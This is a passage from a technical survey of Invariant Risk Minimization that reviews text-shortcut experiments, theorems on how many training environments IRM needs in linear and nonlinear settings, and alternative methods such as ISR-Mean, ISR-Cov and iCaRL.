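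The most favorable evidence for IRM since 2019 comes from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, whose environments suit the method. The authors took three text datasets with balanced classes and gave each a shortcut in one of three ways. They inserted words that tended to agree with the label, inserted words that shared a hidden cause with the label, or selected texts so that an existing feature correlated with the label. The shortcut was stronger in one training environment than in the other. For example, the inserted label words agreed with the label 70% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The authors completely reversed the relation in the test data. The table gives test accuracy in percent, again with ERM first.

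| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews (helpful or not) | News articles (topic) | Film plots (genre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word generated from the label | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection of texts | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM outperformed ERM in all nine settings, by 7 to 58 points. Even a small difference in the shortcut's strength between the two training environments was often enough for IRM to start working, and larger differences generally helped more. The measure of this difference came from an earlier empirical study of IRM by Choe and colleagues (2020). As noisier labels made the legitimate clues less reliable, ERM relied more and more on the shortcut, while IRM's accuracy changed little.

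A second experiment used a correlation already present in the data, between gender and profession in a collection of 397,000 biographies, as with physicians and nurses. Gender matched the typical pattern 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the pattern was reversed for testing. Noise was added to a quarter of the labels. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for pairs with similar biographies, which offer fewer other cues for telling the professions apart. For attorneys and paralegals, the hardest pair, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still no better than chance.

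These are large effects, but the conditions favored IRM. In every experiment, the authors knew what the shortcut was and built environments in which its strength varied. They also kept a pretrained language model, DistilBERT, fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its 768 output features. IRM therefore had to select among existing features rather than learn them, which avoids some of the difficulties theorists have found with large networks. The authors list fully trained language models and naturally occurring environments as future work.

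Model selection also remains a problem. On data like the training data, IRM was less accurate than ERM in all nine settings, by 2 to 12 points. Anyone using training-domain validation to choose between the two methods would therefore have picked ERM every time, even though IRM did better on the reversed test in every setting.

In the study's last experiment, IRM worked as intended, but the results still depended heavily on λ. The researchers added actors' names to film reviews, putting Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. They tested on reviews with no added names, with names that fit this pattern, and with misleading names.

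| Method | Accuracy over all test reviews | Average loss from a misleading name |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 18.6 points |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 14.6 points |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 4.9 points |

With λ = 10, IRM was about as accurate as ERM but still relied heavily on the names. With λ = 100, it relied on them much less, but its accuracy fell even on reviews with no added name, from 75.9% to 71.6%. The 4.9 points may understate the names' effect, since opposite effects in positive and negative reviews partly cancel. A language model has already learned something about these actors in pretraining, so the authors suggest that a name is harder to discard cleanly than a meaningless inserted word. Which λ is better depends on how often misleading names will appear in use, which can't be learned from the training environments.

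## How many environments the linear case needs (2020–2025)

In the experiments where IRM clearly beat ERM, the training data contained a simple shortcut, and two environments were enough to expose it. Photographs and documents usually contain many features that happen to correlate with the label. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) call these environmental features and show that, in a fully linear model, IRM needs more environments than there are environmental features. Otherwise, IRM's best solution relies on environmental features, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

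### The data model

Rosenfeld and colleagues start from a simple account of how the data arise. Each example has a label $y$, which is 1 with probability $\eta$ and −1 otherwise, and two groups of hidden features, which follow normal distributions:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The $d_c$ invariant features in $z_c$ have the same mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in every environment, while the mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ of the $d_e$ environmental features in $z_e$ change between environments. In photographs of cows and camels, $z_c$ might encode the animal's shape and $z_e$ the grass, light and weather. If cows stand on grass more often than camels do in one country and less often in another, the entry for grass in $\mu_e$ is positive in the first country and negative in the second.

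In Rosenfeld and colleagues' setup, the model receives only an input $x=f(z_c,z_e)$, where $f$ mixes the hidden features without losing information. In the linear case, every input is a weighted sum of the hidden features. Their theorem for nonlinear $f$ is even less favorable to IRM. They assume infinitely many examples from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective rather than from noisy estimates.

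If a feature is normally distributed with mean $ym$ and variance $s^2$, the best classifier raises the log-odds of the label by $2m/s^2$ for each unit of the feature. IRM requires this coefficient to be the same in every training environment. The invariant features meet this requirement by construction, so IRM fails only if some combination of environmental features also meets it.

### A combination that looks invariant

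A combination of two environmental features can pass as invariant even when neither feature does alone. In a simple example, both features have variance 1, with means (2, 1) in the first training environment and (1, 2) in the second. The best coefficient for the first feature is 4 in the first environment and 2 in the second, and the reverse holds for the second feature. A featurizer can also output the sum of the two features, divided by √2 to keep its variance at 1. This scaled sum has mean 3/√2, or about 2.12, in both environments, so its best coefficient is about 4.24 in both and it passes as invariant.

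The table shows this combination in several environments. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on the combination in the first two environments, with both labels equally common.

| Environment | Means of the two features | Mean of the combination | Best coefficient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | (2, 1) | 2.12 | 4.24 | 98.3% |
| Second training environment | (1, 2) | 2.12 | 4.24 | 98.3% |
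| New environment, reversed | (−2, −1) | −2.12 | −4.24 | 1.7% |
| Possible third training environment | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 1.41 | 76.0% |
| Another possible third environment | (3, 0) | 2.12 | 4.24 | 98.3% |

Suppose there is also one invariant feature, with mean 1 and variance 1. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 84.1% of the time in every environment, so it is the optimal invariant predictor. IRM instead selects a predictor that uses both the invariant feature and the combination, which gives 99.0% accuracy in training and 6.8% in the reversed environment. ERM learns the same predictor. The two training environments are mirror images of each other, so giving both environmental features the same weight minimizes the pooled error, and the resulting predictor already satisfies IRM's constraint.

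Another algorithm could not reliably do better with these two environments alone without more information about the features. The combination has the same distribution given the label in both environments, so the training data would look identical if the combination were truly invariant.

Adding a third training environment with means (1, 0) makes IRM reject the classifier that uses a coefficient of 4.24 for the combination. The best coefficient in that environment is 1.41, so the classifier is three times too confident there. A third environment with means (3, 0) would not help, even though its individual features look quite different from those in the first two. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) proves the general result that if the features IRM already accepts as invariant have the same relation to the label in a new environment, adding it rules nothing out.

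### The threshold

Theorem 5.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues extends the example to any number of features. A linear featurizer outputs $Az_c+Bz_e$ for some matrices $A$ and $B$, so it ignores the environmental features exactly when $B=0$. Let $E$ be the number of training environments.

- If $E>d_e$ and the environments are not degenerate, every linear featurizer that satisfies IRM's constraint with a nonzero classifier has $B=0$.
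- If $E\le d_e$ and the mean vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some featurizer satisfies the constraint with a $B$ of rank $d_e+1-E$. Its risk is lower than that of the optimal invariant predictor.

It follows that the optimal invariant predictor is IRM's best solution if and only if $E>d_e$.

The proof is easiest to see when all the variances are equal. IRM's constraint then requires $B\mu_e$ to be the same vector in every environment, so $B$ must map the difference between any two mean vectors to zero. With $E$ environments, at most $E-1$ of these differences are independent, which leaves at least $d_e+1-E$ directions for $B$ to use. In the two-feature example, the difference between the first two environments is (1, −1), so $B$ can use only the direction (1, 1). The third environment adds the difference (2, 1) − (1, 0) = (1, 1), which leaves no direction for $B$ to use.

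When the variances differ, the featurizer can use any combination with weights $p$, scaled to length 1, such that

$$p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{in every training environment,}$$

for a single number $\tilde\mu$. The ratio of mean to variance, and hence the best coefficient, is then the same everywhere. This is a system of $E$ linear equations in $d_e$ unknowns, which always has a solution if $E\le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent. The resulting predictor has a lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor because it uses the same invariant features and an informative extra one.

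"Not degenerate" rules out cases like the environment with means (3, 0), whose mean vector lies on the line through the other two. The theorem also has a condition on the variances, which the two-feature example violates because all its variances are equal, but the argument from differences covers that case. Environments chosen at random from a continuous distribution satisfy both conditions with probability 1.

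### Comparison with the 2019 bound

Arjovsky and colleagues' 2019 theorem required about $d-r+d/r$ environments for an input of dimension $d$ and a featurizer of rank $r$. For an input of dimension 100 with 10 invariant and 90 environmental features, the ideal featurizer has rank 10, so the old formula gives 100 environments and the new one gives 91.

The gap is much larger when the input has many more dimensions than hidden features. For an image with 784 pixels that depends on only 5 invariant and 15 environmental features, the old formula gives about 936 environments and the new one gives 16. Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that the 2019 result does not connect the rank of the featurizer to the objective that IRM minimizes, so it offers no guarantee about the solution IRM finds. They further object that the result gives no lower bound, so it does not establish what happens with fewer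 environments.

In return, the new theorem needs stronger assumptions about the features, which must be normally distributed and independent of one another given the label. This is only a minor weakness in a negative result, because a method that fails on such simple data is unlikely to be reliable on photographs.

They also checked the threshold in an experiment with 3 invariant and 6 environmental features. The invariant features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the environmental features allowed 99.8% as long as their relation to the label did not change. In five runs, they increased the number of training environments and tested on data with that relation reversed. With up to six environments, IRM performed about as badly as ERM. With more than six, it did far better and behaved much like the optimal invariant predictor. IRM occasionally found the invariant solution with exactly six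 environments, perhaps because the bad solution is then a single point and the optimizer can miss it. Training was unstable and often ended at the ERM solution unless they carefully tuned the penalty weight and the learning rate.

Rosenfeld and colleagues remarked when presenting the paper at a conference in 2021 that having more environments than environmental features "seems unachievable in practice". A photograph can vary in hundreds of incidental ways, but the photographic datasets in DomainBed have between four and six environments. The requirement is easier to meet when researchers design the environments themselves and know which few features to vary, as in the text experiments that favored IRM.

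### Environmental features alone

The predictor in Theorem 5.1 still uses the invariant features, so one might hope that it relies on the environmental ones only slightly. Theorem 5.3 shows that the reliance can be total. If $E\le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent, IRM's constraint admits a predictor that uses only environmental features. This predictor makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

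$$\sigma_e\tilde\mu>\frac{\lVert\mu_c\rVert}{\sigma_c}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\,\sigma_e\tilde\mu\,\frac{\lVert\mu_c\rVert}{\sigma_c}\ \ge\ \left|\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right|.$$

The left side of the first condition measures how well the apparently invariant combination separates the two classes, and the right side measures how well all the invariant features together separate them. In the two-feature example, the values are 2.12 and 1. The second condition excludes very unbalanced labels, and in the example it fails only if one label makes up more than about 98.6% of the data.

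This predictor is not IRM's best solution, because adding the invariant features would lower its error further. But it shows that a predictor can satisfy the constraint and achieve lower training error than the intended solution without learning anything about the animal.

To see how often the first condition holds, Rosenfeld and colleagues drew the environmental means at random and calculated the left side. With variance 1, it was close to $\sqrt{d_e-E}$, and they took $\sqrt{d_c}$ as a typical value for the right side. The purely environmental predictor therefore keeps its advantage until $E$ reaches roughly $d_e-d_c$, which is about 90 environments when there are 100 environmental and 10 invariant features.

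The results extend to several methods that others proposed as improvements on IRM. One of them, risk extrapolation, penalizes differences in risk between environments. In the two-feature example, the misleading predictor has the same risk in both training environments, so its penalty is zero whatever the penalty weight. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this more generally for environments with equal variances, and they prove a version of Theorem 5.3 for risk extrapolation in which the variances may differ.

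### Diversity matters more than the count

The threshold $E>d_e$ treats all environments that are not degenerate alike. With finite data, a third environment that lies almost on the line through the other two is nearly useless. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that the number of environments matters less than how they differ. They summarize the differences in a matrix,

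$$\mathcal{F}=\sum_{e<e'}(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})^\top,$$

whose smallest eigenvalue measures how well the environments expose the environmental direction that they vary least. In the two-feature example, this eigenvalue is 0 with the first two environments. It rises to 2 with a third environment at (1, 0), and remains 0 with one at (3, 0). Either choice increases the largest difference in a single feature from 1 to 2, so looking at the features one at a time would not show which environment to add.

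When the environments do expose every direction, Zhou and colleagues find that the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures how far apart the environments are. Halving the separation therefore quadruples the number of examples needed. A few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones, which suggests checking the diversity of the training environments before attributing a failure to the algorithm.

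### Methods that need fewer environments

IRM checks only whether the best classifier is the same in every environment, not whether the features have the same distribution. Suppose the environmental features in the two-feature example keep their means of (2, 1) in the first environment and (1, 2) in the second, but have variance 2 in the second environment. The second feature then has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 2 and variance 2 in the second. Its best coefficient is 2 in both, so it passes IRM's test on its own, even though its variance doubles, which is easy to detect.

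*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simpler algorithm, ISR-Mean, which averages the inputs of the positive examples in each environment and looks for directions in which these averages do not vary. It then trains an ordinary classifier on those directions. With one invariant and two environmental features, the averages from three environments lie in a plane, and the direction perpendicular to the plane is the invariant one. With two environments, the averages lie on a line and do not vary in any direction perpendicular to it, so the algorithm cannot identify the invariant one. ISR-Mean therefore needs $d_e+1$ environments for $d_e$ environmental features, the same number as IRM. Its advantage is computational, because its standard matrix calculations and convex optimization reliably find the best solution.

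The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares covariances instead of averages. In this data model, subtracting one environment's covariance matrix from another's cancels the contribution of the invariant features, so the invariant directions are those in which the difference is zero. Two environments are enough, regardless of the number of environmental features, provided that $\sigma_e^2$ differs between them. ISR-Cov would work in the modified example but not in the original one, where all the variances are 1. Both algorithms must also be given the number of invariant features.

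*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) reduces the number of environments the first algorithm needs to about $d_e/k+1$ for problems with $k$ classes, because each class supplies its own set of averages. With 90 environmental features and ten classes, that is 10 environments instead of 91. The regression version still needs $d_e+1$.

Wang and colleagues tested their two methods on artificial data with five invariant and five environmental features. ISR-Mean reliably matched the optimal invariant predictor with more than five environments, and ISR-Cov matched it with two or more when the variances differed. They then applied the methods to the features of trained neural networks on three real datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent for the worst-performing group, such as water birds photographed on land. Group DRO is a training method that minimizes the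 error of the worst group.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM, then ISR-Mean | ERM, then ISR-Cov | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | 62.9 | 76.1 | 82.5 | 90.8 |
| CelebA (hair color) | 46.4 | 55.4 | 79.7 | 88.2 |
| MultiNLI (relation between sentences) | 66.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 | 78.4 |

Both methods improved considerably on ERM, though Group DRO alone did better. On CelebA, ISR-Cov's gain came with a fall in average accuracy from 95.1% to 90.1%. These results don't test the theorems, because each dataset has only two environments and nobody knows how many environmental features the networks learned. With two environments, ISR-Mean's guarantee would apply only if there were just one such feature.

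Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, had earlier found a method for which the required number of environments grows only with the logarithm of $d_e$. They assume that the covariance matrix of the environmental features contains a random component, drawn separately for each environment. Their algorithm divides the environments into small groups. With the first group, it finds the largest set of directions in which the label-conditional covariances match and discards the rest. It then uses the next group to repeat the search within the remaining directions. A combination of environmental features that matches by coincidence in one group is unlikely to match in another, so each round removes at least about half of the remaining environmental dimensions. Ten rounds would reduce 1,024 environmental dimensions to one. Each round needs only a few environments,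 up to logarithmic factors.

Chen and colleagues use a geometric argument to prove that IRM can still fail when $E\le d_e$, even with random covariances. Each environment restricts the weights on the environmental features to an ellipsoid that passes through the origin. If there are as many environments as environmental features, the ellipsoids generally meet at an even number of points. They all meet at the origin, where the weights are zero, so they must also meet somewhere else. In the original two-feature example, the ellipsoids are two circles that cross at (0, 0) and at the misleading combination, (1.5, 1.5).

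In experiments with 3 invariant and 32 environmental features, the new algorithm was more accurate than IRM and ERM when given the same number of environments, between 3 and 15. CORAL, the feature-matching method from the DomainBed comparison, also needed far fewer environments than IRM. On digit images with an added row of misleading noise, the researchers tested only variants of CORAL, because the first stage of their own algorithm ignores the labels and would not have found useful features. They also mention a method that needs only a constant number of environments under the same assumptions, but call it "extremely brittle".

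All these methods assume that the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment given the label. IRM deliberately avoids this assumption, which would rule out the true cause in the 2019 regression example. The number of environments needed therefore depends on what one assumes about the invariant features.

### Two environments can suffice in principle

The number of environments needed also changes if the features are given as separate variables that a method can only keep or drop. In the original two-feature example, the method can then no longer combine the features into the misleading sum. Any subset that includes either environmental feature gives different regression coefficients in the two environments, so two environments are enough to rule out both features.

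In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) study this setting for linear regression. A finite number of environments is enough to identify the right variables if every subset containing a misleading variable gives different coefficients in at least two environments, but finding those variables can be computationally hard. Gu and colleagues prove that, even when the covariances are known exactly, it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty subset has the same nonzero coefficients in two environments. No efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem remains hard even when the data identify a unique answer, or when the goal is only a reasonably accurate prediction. Under additional assumptions, they obtain efficient estimates.

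Zhou and colleagues report a related barrier that also appears with two environments. They construct problems that an exhaustive search could solve with a moderate amount of data, but that no efficient algorithm can solve if a certain sparse-recovery problem is as hard as they assume. The result has less to do with spurious correlations than the paper's title suggests. Only one feature in their construction changes its relation to the label, and it is easy to spot. The difficulty comes from finding the useful combination among the other features, which would be just as hard with a single environment.

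### Domains drawn at random

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, study how many training domains, or environments, are needed to learn a classifier that works in new domains, when both are drawn at random from the same population. They want the classifier's error to stay below a threshold $\tau$, say 30%, in all but a small fraction of new domains. They assume that some available classifier achieves a slightly lower error, $\tau-\alpha$, in every domain, but not that any features are invariant.

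Their answer depends on a quantity they call the domain shattering dimension. It is the size of the largest set of domains that the available classifiers can split in every possible way, so that for each subset some classifier has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ on the domains in it and above $\tau$ on the others. If this dimension is $s$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over a sample of $n$ domains, the fraction of new domains with an error above $\tau$ is at most of order

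$$\frac{s\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

A learner can pick the classifier whose highest error across the training domains is smallest. A lower bound nearly matches this method's guarantee, for a slightly enlarged family of domains and a stricter threshold, so other methods cannot do much better in general. ERM can fail because it minimizes only the average error. It would select a classifier with no errors in half of the domains and 50% errors in the rest over one with 30% errors everywhere.

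The dimension $s$ is at most of order $v\log(1/\alpha)$, where $v$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. For linear classifiers, $v$ is one more than the number of input dimensions, so in the worst case the number of domains that suffices again grows about linearly with the input dimension. Far fewer domains can suffice if they resemble one another.

Suppose that one environment in ten is reversed in the two-feature example. A random sample of 30 environments has a 96% chance of including a reversed one. Once the sample contains environments with means (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−2, −1), minimizing the worst error gives the optimal invariant predictor without an invariance penalty. If reversed environments never occur in the population, the same procedure learns to rely on the misleading combination, which is correct by the standard of Dwork and colleagues.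 Their guarantee does not cover the case IRM was designed for, where the reversal first appears after training.

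## Why the method can fail with nonlinear features (2020–2021)

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that having enough environments would rule out environmental features for neural networks, as it does in the linear case. Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it does not. They proved that when the featurizer can be any function, a predictor can appear almost perfectly invariant in every training environment and still behave like the ERM predictor in environments far from the training ones.

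### Why counting environments stops working

Suppose a single environmental feature has variance 1. Its mean for positive examples is 1 in the first training environment and 2 in the second, and its mean for negative examples is −1 in the first and −2 in the second. The best coefficient for the feature is 2 in the first environment and 4 in the second, so no linear featurizer can use the feature and satisfy IRM's constraint.

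A nonlinear featurizer can divide the feature's range into bands. For example, it can output +1 when the feature is below −3 or between 0 and 3, and −1 otherwise. The table shows how often this output matches the label.

| Environment | Mean for positive examples | Output matches label |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 1 | 81.9% |
| Second training environment | 2 | 81.9% |
| New environment, reversed | −1 | 18.1% |
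| New environment, stronger relation | 5 | 2.3% |

If the cutoffs are at about ±3.0002 instead of ±3, the two training percentages are equal and the output passes IRM's test exactly. Combining the output with an invariant feature that is right 84.1% of the time raises training accuracy to 89.4%, so IRM selects the combination. In the reversed environment, the combined predictor is right only 66.3% of the time.

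A third training environment with mean 3 would rule out this pattern, because the output would match the label only half the time there. Other patterns would still work, because each environment adds only one equation and a featurizer can have as many bands as it takes to solve them all. Lyapunov's convexity theorem, a result about dividing up a space, guarantees a solution for any finite number of environments unless the feature carries no information about the label in one of them or two of them are exact opposites. In either case, ERM trained on only that environment, or on that pair weighted equally, would ignore the feature too.

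### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They keep their data model but let the input be any function of the hidden features that loses no information. The featurizer can also be any function, while the classifier on top of it stays linear. Because the exact constraint is hard to analyze in this setting, they study the penalized objective that people use in practice. Their Theorem 6.1 rests on a featurizer built in three steps:

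1. In the space of environmental features, draw two balls for each training environment, one around the mean $\mu_e$ of the positive examples and one around the mean $-\mu_e$ of the negative ones. Each ball has radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon\,\sigma_e^2 d_e}$, where $\varepsilon$ is any number greater than 1.
2. If an example's environmental features lie inside any of the balls, output the invariant features and put zeros in place of the environmental ones.
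3. If they lie outside all the balls, output everything.

The classifier gives the invariant features their ideal coefficients and the environmental features the coefficients that ERM would learn. Inside the balls, the environmental features are zero, so the predictor is identical to the optimal invariant predictor. Outside the balls, it is identical to ERM's predictor.

The radius works because of how normal distributions behave in many dimensions. The squared distance of an example from its mean averages $\sigma_e^2 d_e$ and rarely differs from this by a large proportion, so a slightly larger ball contains nearly everything. The fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

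$$p=\exp\!\big\{-d_e\,\min\big(\varepsilon-1,\ (\varepsilon-1)^2\big)/8\big\}.$$

With 100 environmental features, variance 1 and $\varepsilon=2$, the radius is about 14.1 and $p=\exp(-12.5)$, or about 4 in a million. This is an upper bound on the chance that an example falls outside its own ball. The actual chance is about 1 in 85 million, so even a dataset as large as DomainNet would probably contain no such example. The construction needs many environmental features or larger balls, since with 10 features and $\varepsilon=2$ the bound rises to 29%.

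IRM's penalty barely registers the difference between this predictor and the optimal invariant one. Examples inside the balls contribute nothing to the gradient, and the rest contribute an amount proportional to $p$, which the penalty then squares. The theorem bounds the average penalty by a constant times

$$p^2\big(c_\varepsilon d_e+\overline{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\big),$$

where $c_\varepsilon$ depends only on $\varepsilon$ and the last term is the average squared length of the mean vectors. If that average is 100, the bound in the proof comes to about $3\times10^{-8}$ for the example above. Even λ = 100,000, the largest value in DomainBed's search range, would add only about 0.003 to the objective.

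The constructed predictor may even have the lower training error. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that it uses more information outside the balls, which lowers its error there. This gain is proportional to $p$ and the penalty to $p^2$, so for a fixed λ the gain exceeds the penalty once there are enough environmental features.

Several alternatives to IRM also fail to rule out this predictor. It matches the optimal invariant predictor on all but a fraction $p$ of the training data, so the variance of its error rate between environments is at most $p^2/4$, and risk extrapolation hardly penalizes it.

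### How different the test environment must be

Now suppose the test environment's mean is at least $(\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ away from every $\mu_e$ and every $-\mu_e$, again with all variances equal to 1. With $E$ training environments, the fraction of test examples that fall inside a ball, and so still get the invariant treatment, is at most

$$q=\frac{2E}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}\,\exp(-\delta^2).$$

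For five training environments, 100 environmental features, $\varepsilon=2$ and $\delta=3$, the required distance is about 44 and $q$ is about 2 in 10,000. On all the other test examples, the predictor makes the same predictions as ERM.

A distance of 44 is large, since training means drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1 in each dimension would typically be only about 14 apart. But Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula for $q$ is very loose, because one step of the proof uses a variance of $d_e$ where the correct value is 1. A direct calculation suggests that a distance of about 15 already leaves fewer than 2 in 10,000 test examples inside the balls. Their informal claim, made when presenting the paper, that a "slightly different" test distribution is enough is therefore closer to the truth than the published bound suggests.

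Behaving like ERM does no harm if the environmental features still predict the label in the usual way. The last part of the theorem covers the case where their relation to the label is reversed. It writes the test mean as $-\sum_e\alpha_e\mu_e$, a reversed combination of the training means, and requires that

$$\sum_e\alpha_e\lVert\mu_e\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2/\sigma_c^2+|\beta_0|/2+\sigma_{\text{ERM}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

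The numerator measures what the reversed features have to overcome. It combines the strength of the invariant features, a term $\beta_0$ that is zero when both labels are equally common, and the standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{ERM}}$ of the ERM classifier's score. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, allows for ERM's environmental coefficients being less than ideal in individual training environments. If the condition holds, the predictor's error rate on the test environment is greater than $0.975-q$, which in the example is over 97%, far worse than guessing.

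For this to happen, the test environment has to do more than reverse a training environment. Suppose all the training means are close to one vector $m$ of length 10. A test environment with mean $-m$ almost exactly reverses the training environments, but its examples fall inside the balls around the negative training examples. The predictor ignores the environmental features there and does as well as the optimal invariant predictor. It fails if the mean is $-2.5m$, which is about 15 units from the center of the negative training examples. The theorem therefore applies to reversed environments that also lie outside the range of the training data.

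### Objections to the construction

Kamath and colleagues object that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the featurizer memorize them. They also cite Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), who argue that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only when the environments overlap substantially. The objection is slightly inaccurate, because the theorem requires only that the test data lie where training data are rare, and the training environments themselves can overlap. Colored MNIST does not meet this condition, at least if each image is described only by its digit class and color. All four combinations of class and color occur in every environment, so a featurizer cannot treat the test environment differently.

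However, IRM can fail even when environments overlap heavily, as the two training environments do in the example with bands. If the labels are balanced, the environmental feature even has the same overall distribution in the reversed environment as in the first training environment. The featurizer can still use this feature because its values are continuous and can be grouped as needed.

Another weakness is that the constructed predictor's penalty is small but not zero. If λ grows without limit while the number of environmental features stays fixed, the penalty eventually outweighs any reduction in training error, and the predictor no longer beats the optimal invariant one. Theorem 6.1 is therefore a result about the approximate objective. The exact constraint does not solve the problem either, because the bands have a penalty of exactly zero.

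The most important limitation is that the theorem proves only that a bad solution exists, not that gradient descent finds it. A network would have to learn a sharp switch in a region with almost no training data, where doing so would improve the training objective very little. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained IRM only on linear data, so they offer no experimental evidence that networks learn anything like their construction. But the data also provide almost no signal against such behavior, so what a network does outside the balls depends mainly on its architecture and training procedure, and little on the invariance penalty. In their talk, Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested that limiting the featurizer's complexity might help, but left the question open.

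They also argue that IRM would work if the training environments covered the whole feature space, but that ERM would then generalize just as well. Colored MNIST is a counterexample to the claim about ERM if "covering" means only that every kind of input appears in training. Its training environments contain every combination of digit class and color, and ERM still fails when the relation between color and label is reversed. The argument is more convincing if the training environments must also cover the possible relations between features and labels, because including reversed environments would make color less predictive during training, so ERM would rely on it less too.

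### When invariance carries over

These examples all raise the concern that a feature can be invariant across the training environments but not across the others. Kamath and colleagues look for conditions that rule this out. They describe a family of environments by a parameter θ, such as the strength of a correlation, and assume that the training environments cover only some values of θ.

Their Proposition 7 states that a continuous family of environments is not enough, even with infinitely many training environments. The proof uses a simplified Colored MNIST with one bit for the digit class and one for the color. As θ rises from 0 to ¼, the color bit's error rate rises from 0 to 30%, while the digit bit's stays at 10%. Above ¼, the color bit's error rate stays at 30% and the digit bit's climbs toward 100%. Training on every environment with θ below ¼ would correctly identify the digit as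 invariant there, but a predictor based on the digit would almost always be wrong near θ = 1.

Proposition 8 rules out such changes by requiring the family to be analytic, which means that the probability of each combination of input and label is a function of θ so smooth that its values on any small interval determine it everywhere. If there are also only finitely many possible inputs and labels, two environments are enough for IRM in its full form, because any feature that is invariant across both is invariant across the whole family. This can fail only for pairs of environments that have probability zero when their values of θ are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

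The proof covers every group of inputs that a featurizer could merge into one output. The average label within a group either stays constant across the whole family of environments or differs between almost all pairs of them. Since there are finitely many groups, the pairs in which any of the varying averages happen to match have probability zero in total. For scalar IRM, the proof requires infinitely many training environments, whose θ values form a set with positive volume.

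When there are infinitely many possible inputs, Kamath and colleagues need such an infinite set of environments for full IRM as well. They did not know whether a finite number could be enough, but the example with bands shows that in general it cannot. The normal distributions in that example form an analytic family, yet for any finite set of positive means, some pattern of bands is invariant across the set and not across the whole family.

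Proposition 8 applies in principle to digital images, because they are finite in number, but it excludes only features that are exactly invariant by coincidence. If the environmental feature in the example could take only finitely many values, the cutoffs between bands could no longer be placed exactly where they need to be, and the two training percentages would almost certainly differ. With finely spaced values, though, the difference could be far too small to detect in any real dataset. Theorem 6.1 is about such almost invariant features.

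*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) gives a more optimistic result. Toyota and Fukumizu consider all environments in which the label has the same relation to one part of the input, and they allow any continuous featurizer and classifier. They prove that IRM then minimizes the worst-case risk over all these environments, seen and unseen. The training data must cover all values of the invariant part, and the featurizer must have more output dimensions than that part has. The theorem also assumes that the features invariant across the training environments are exactly those invariant across all environments. Toyota and Fukumizu write that sufficient conditions for this are not known in their setting. The theorem therefore supports IRM's objective but does not establish how many training environments are needed to achieve it.

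### Recovering the hidden features first

Another approach is to reconstruct the hidden features before deciding which ones to use, which is impossible without further assumptions. If two hidden features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, rotating each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin produces two new features that are also independent and standard normal. Each new feature is a mixture of the original two, and one cannot tell from the data which pair is real. The usual remedies, listed in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026), are to restrict the function that produces the inputs, assume that it is sparse, or use the way the hidden features' distribution varies with something observable, such as time or the environment.

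*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduces iCaRL, a method that uses variation between environments. It first fits a generative model, a neural network that learns to reproduce the inputs from hidden features. It then looks for the direct causes of the label among the recovered features. Two causes of the same effect become more dependent on each other once the effect is known, so the method tests each pair of features for this. Finally, it trains an ordinary predictor on the causes.

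Lu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data this gives the best possible worst-case performance across environments. Their main assumptions are:

- The hidden features produce the input in the same way in every environment, and different features never produce the same input, apart from noise.
- The label depends on its direct causes in the same way everywhere, with no unobserved common causes.
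- Given the label and the environment, the hidden features follow a distribution from a broad class called the exponential family.
- The $k$ parameters of that distribution vary in $k$ independent ways across combinations of label and environment, which requires at least $k+1$ combinations.

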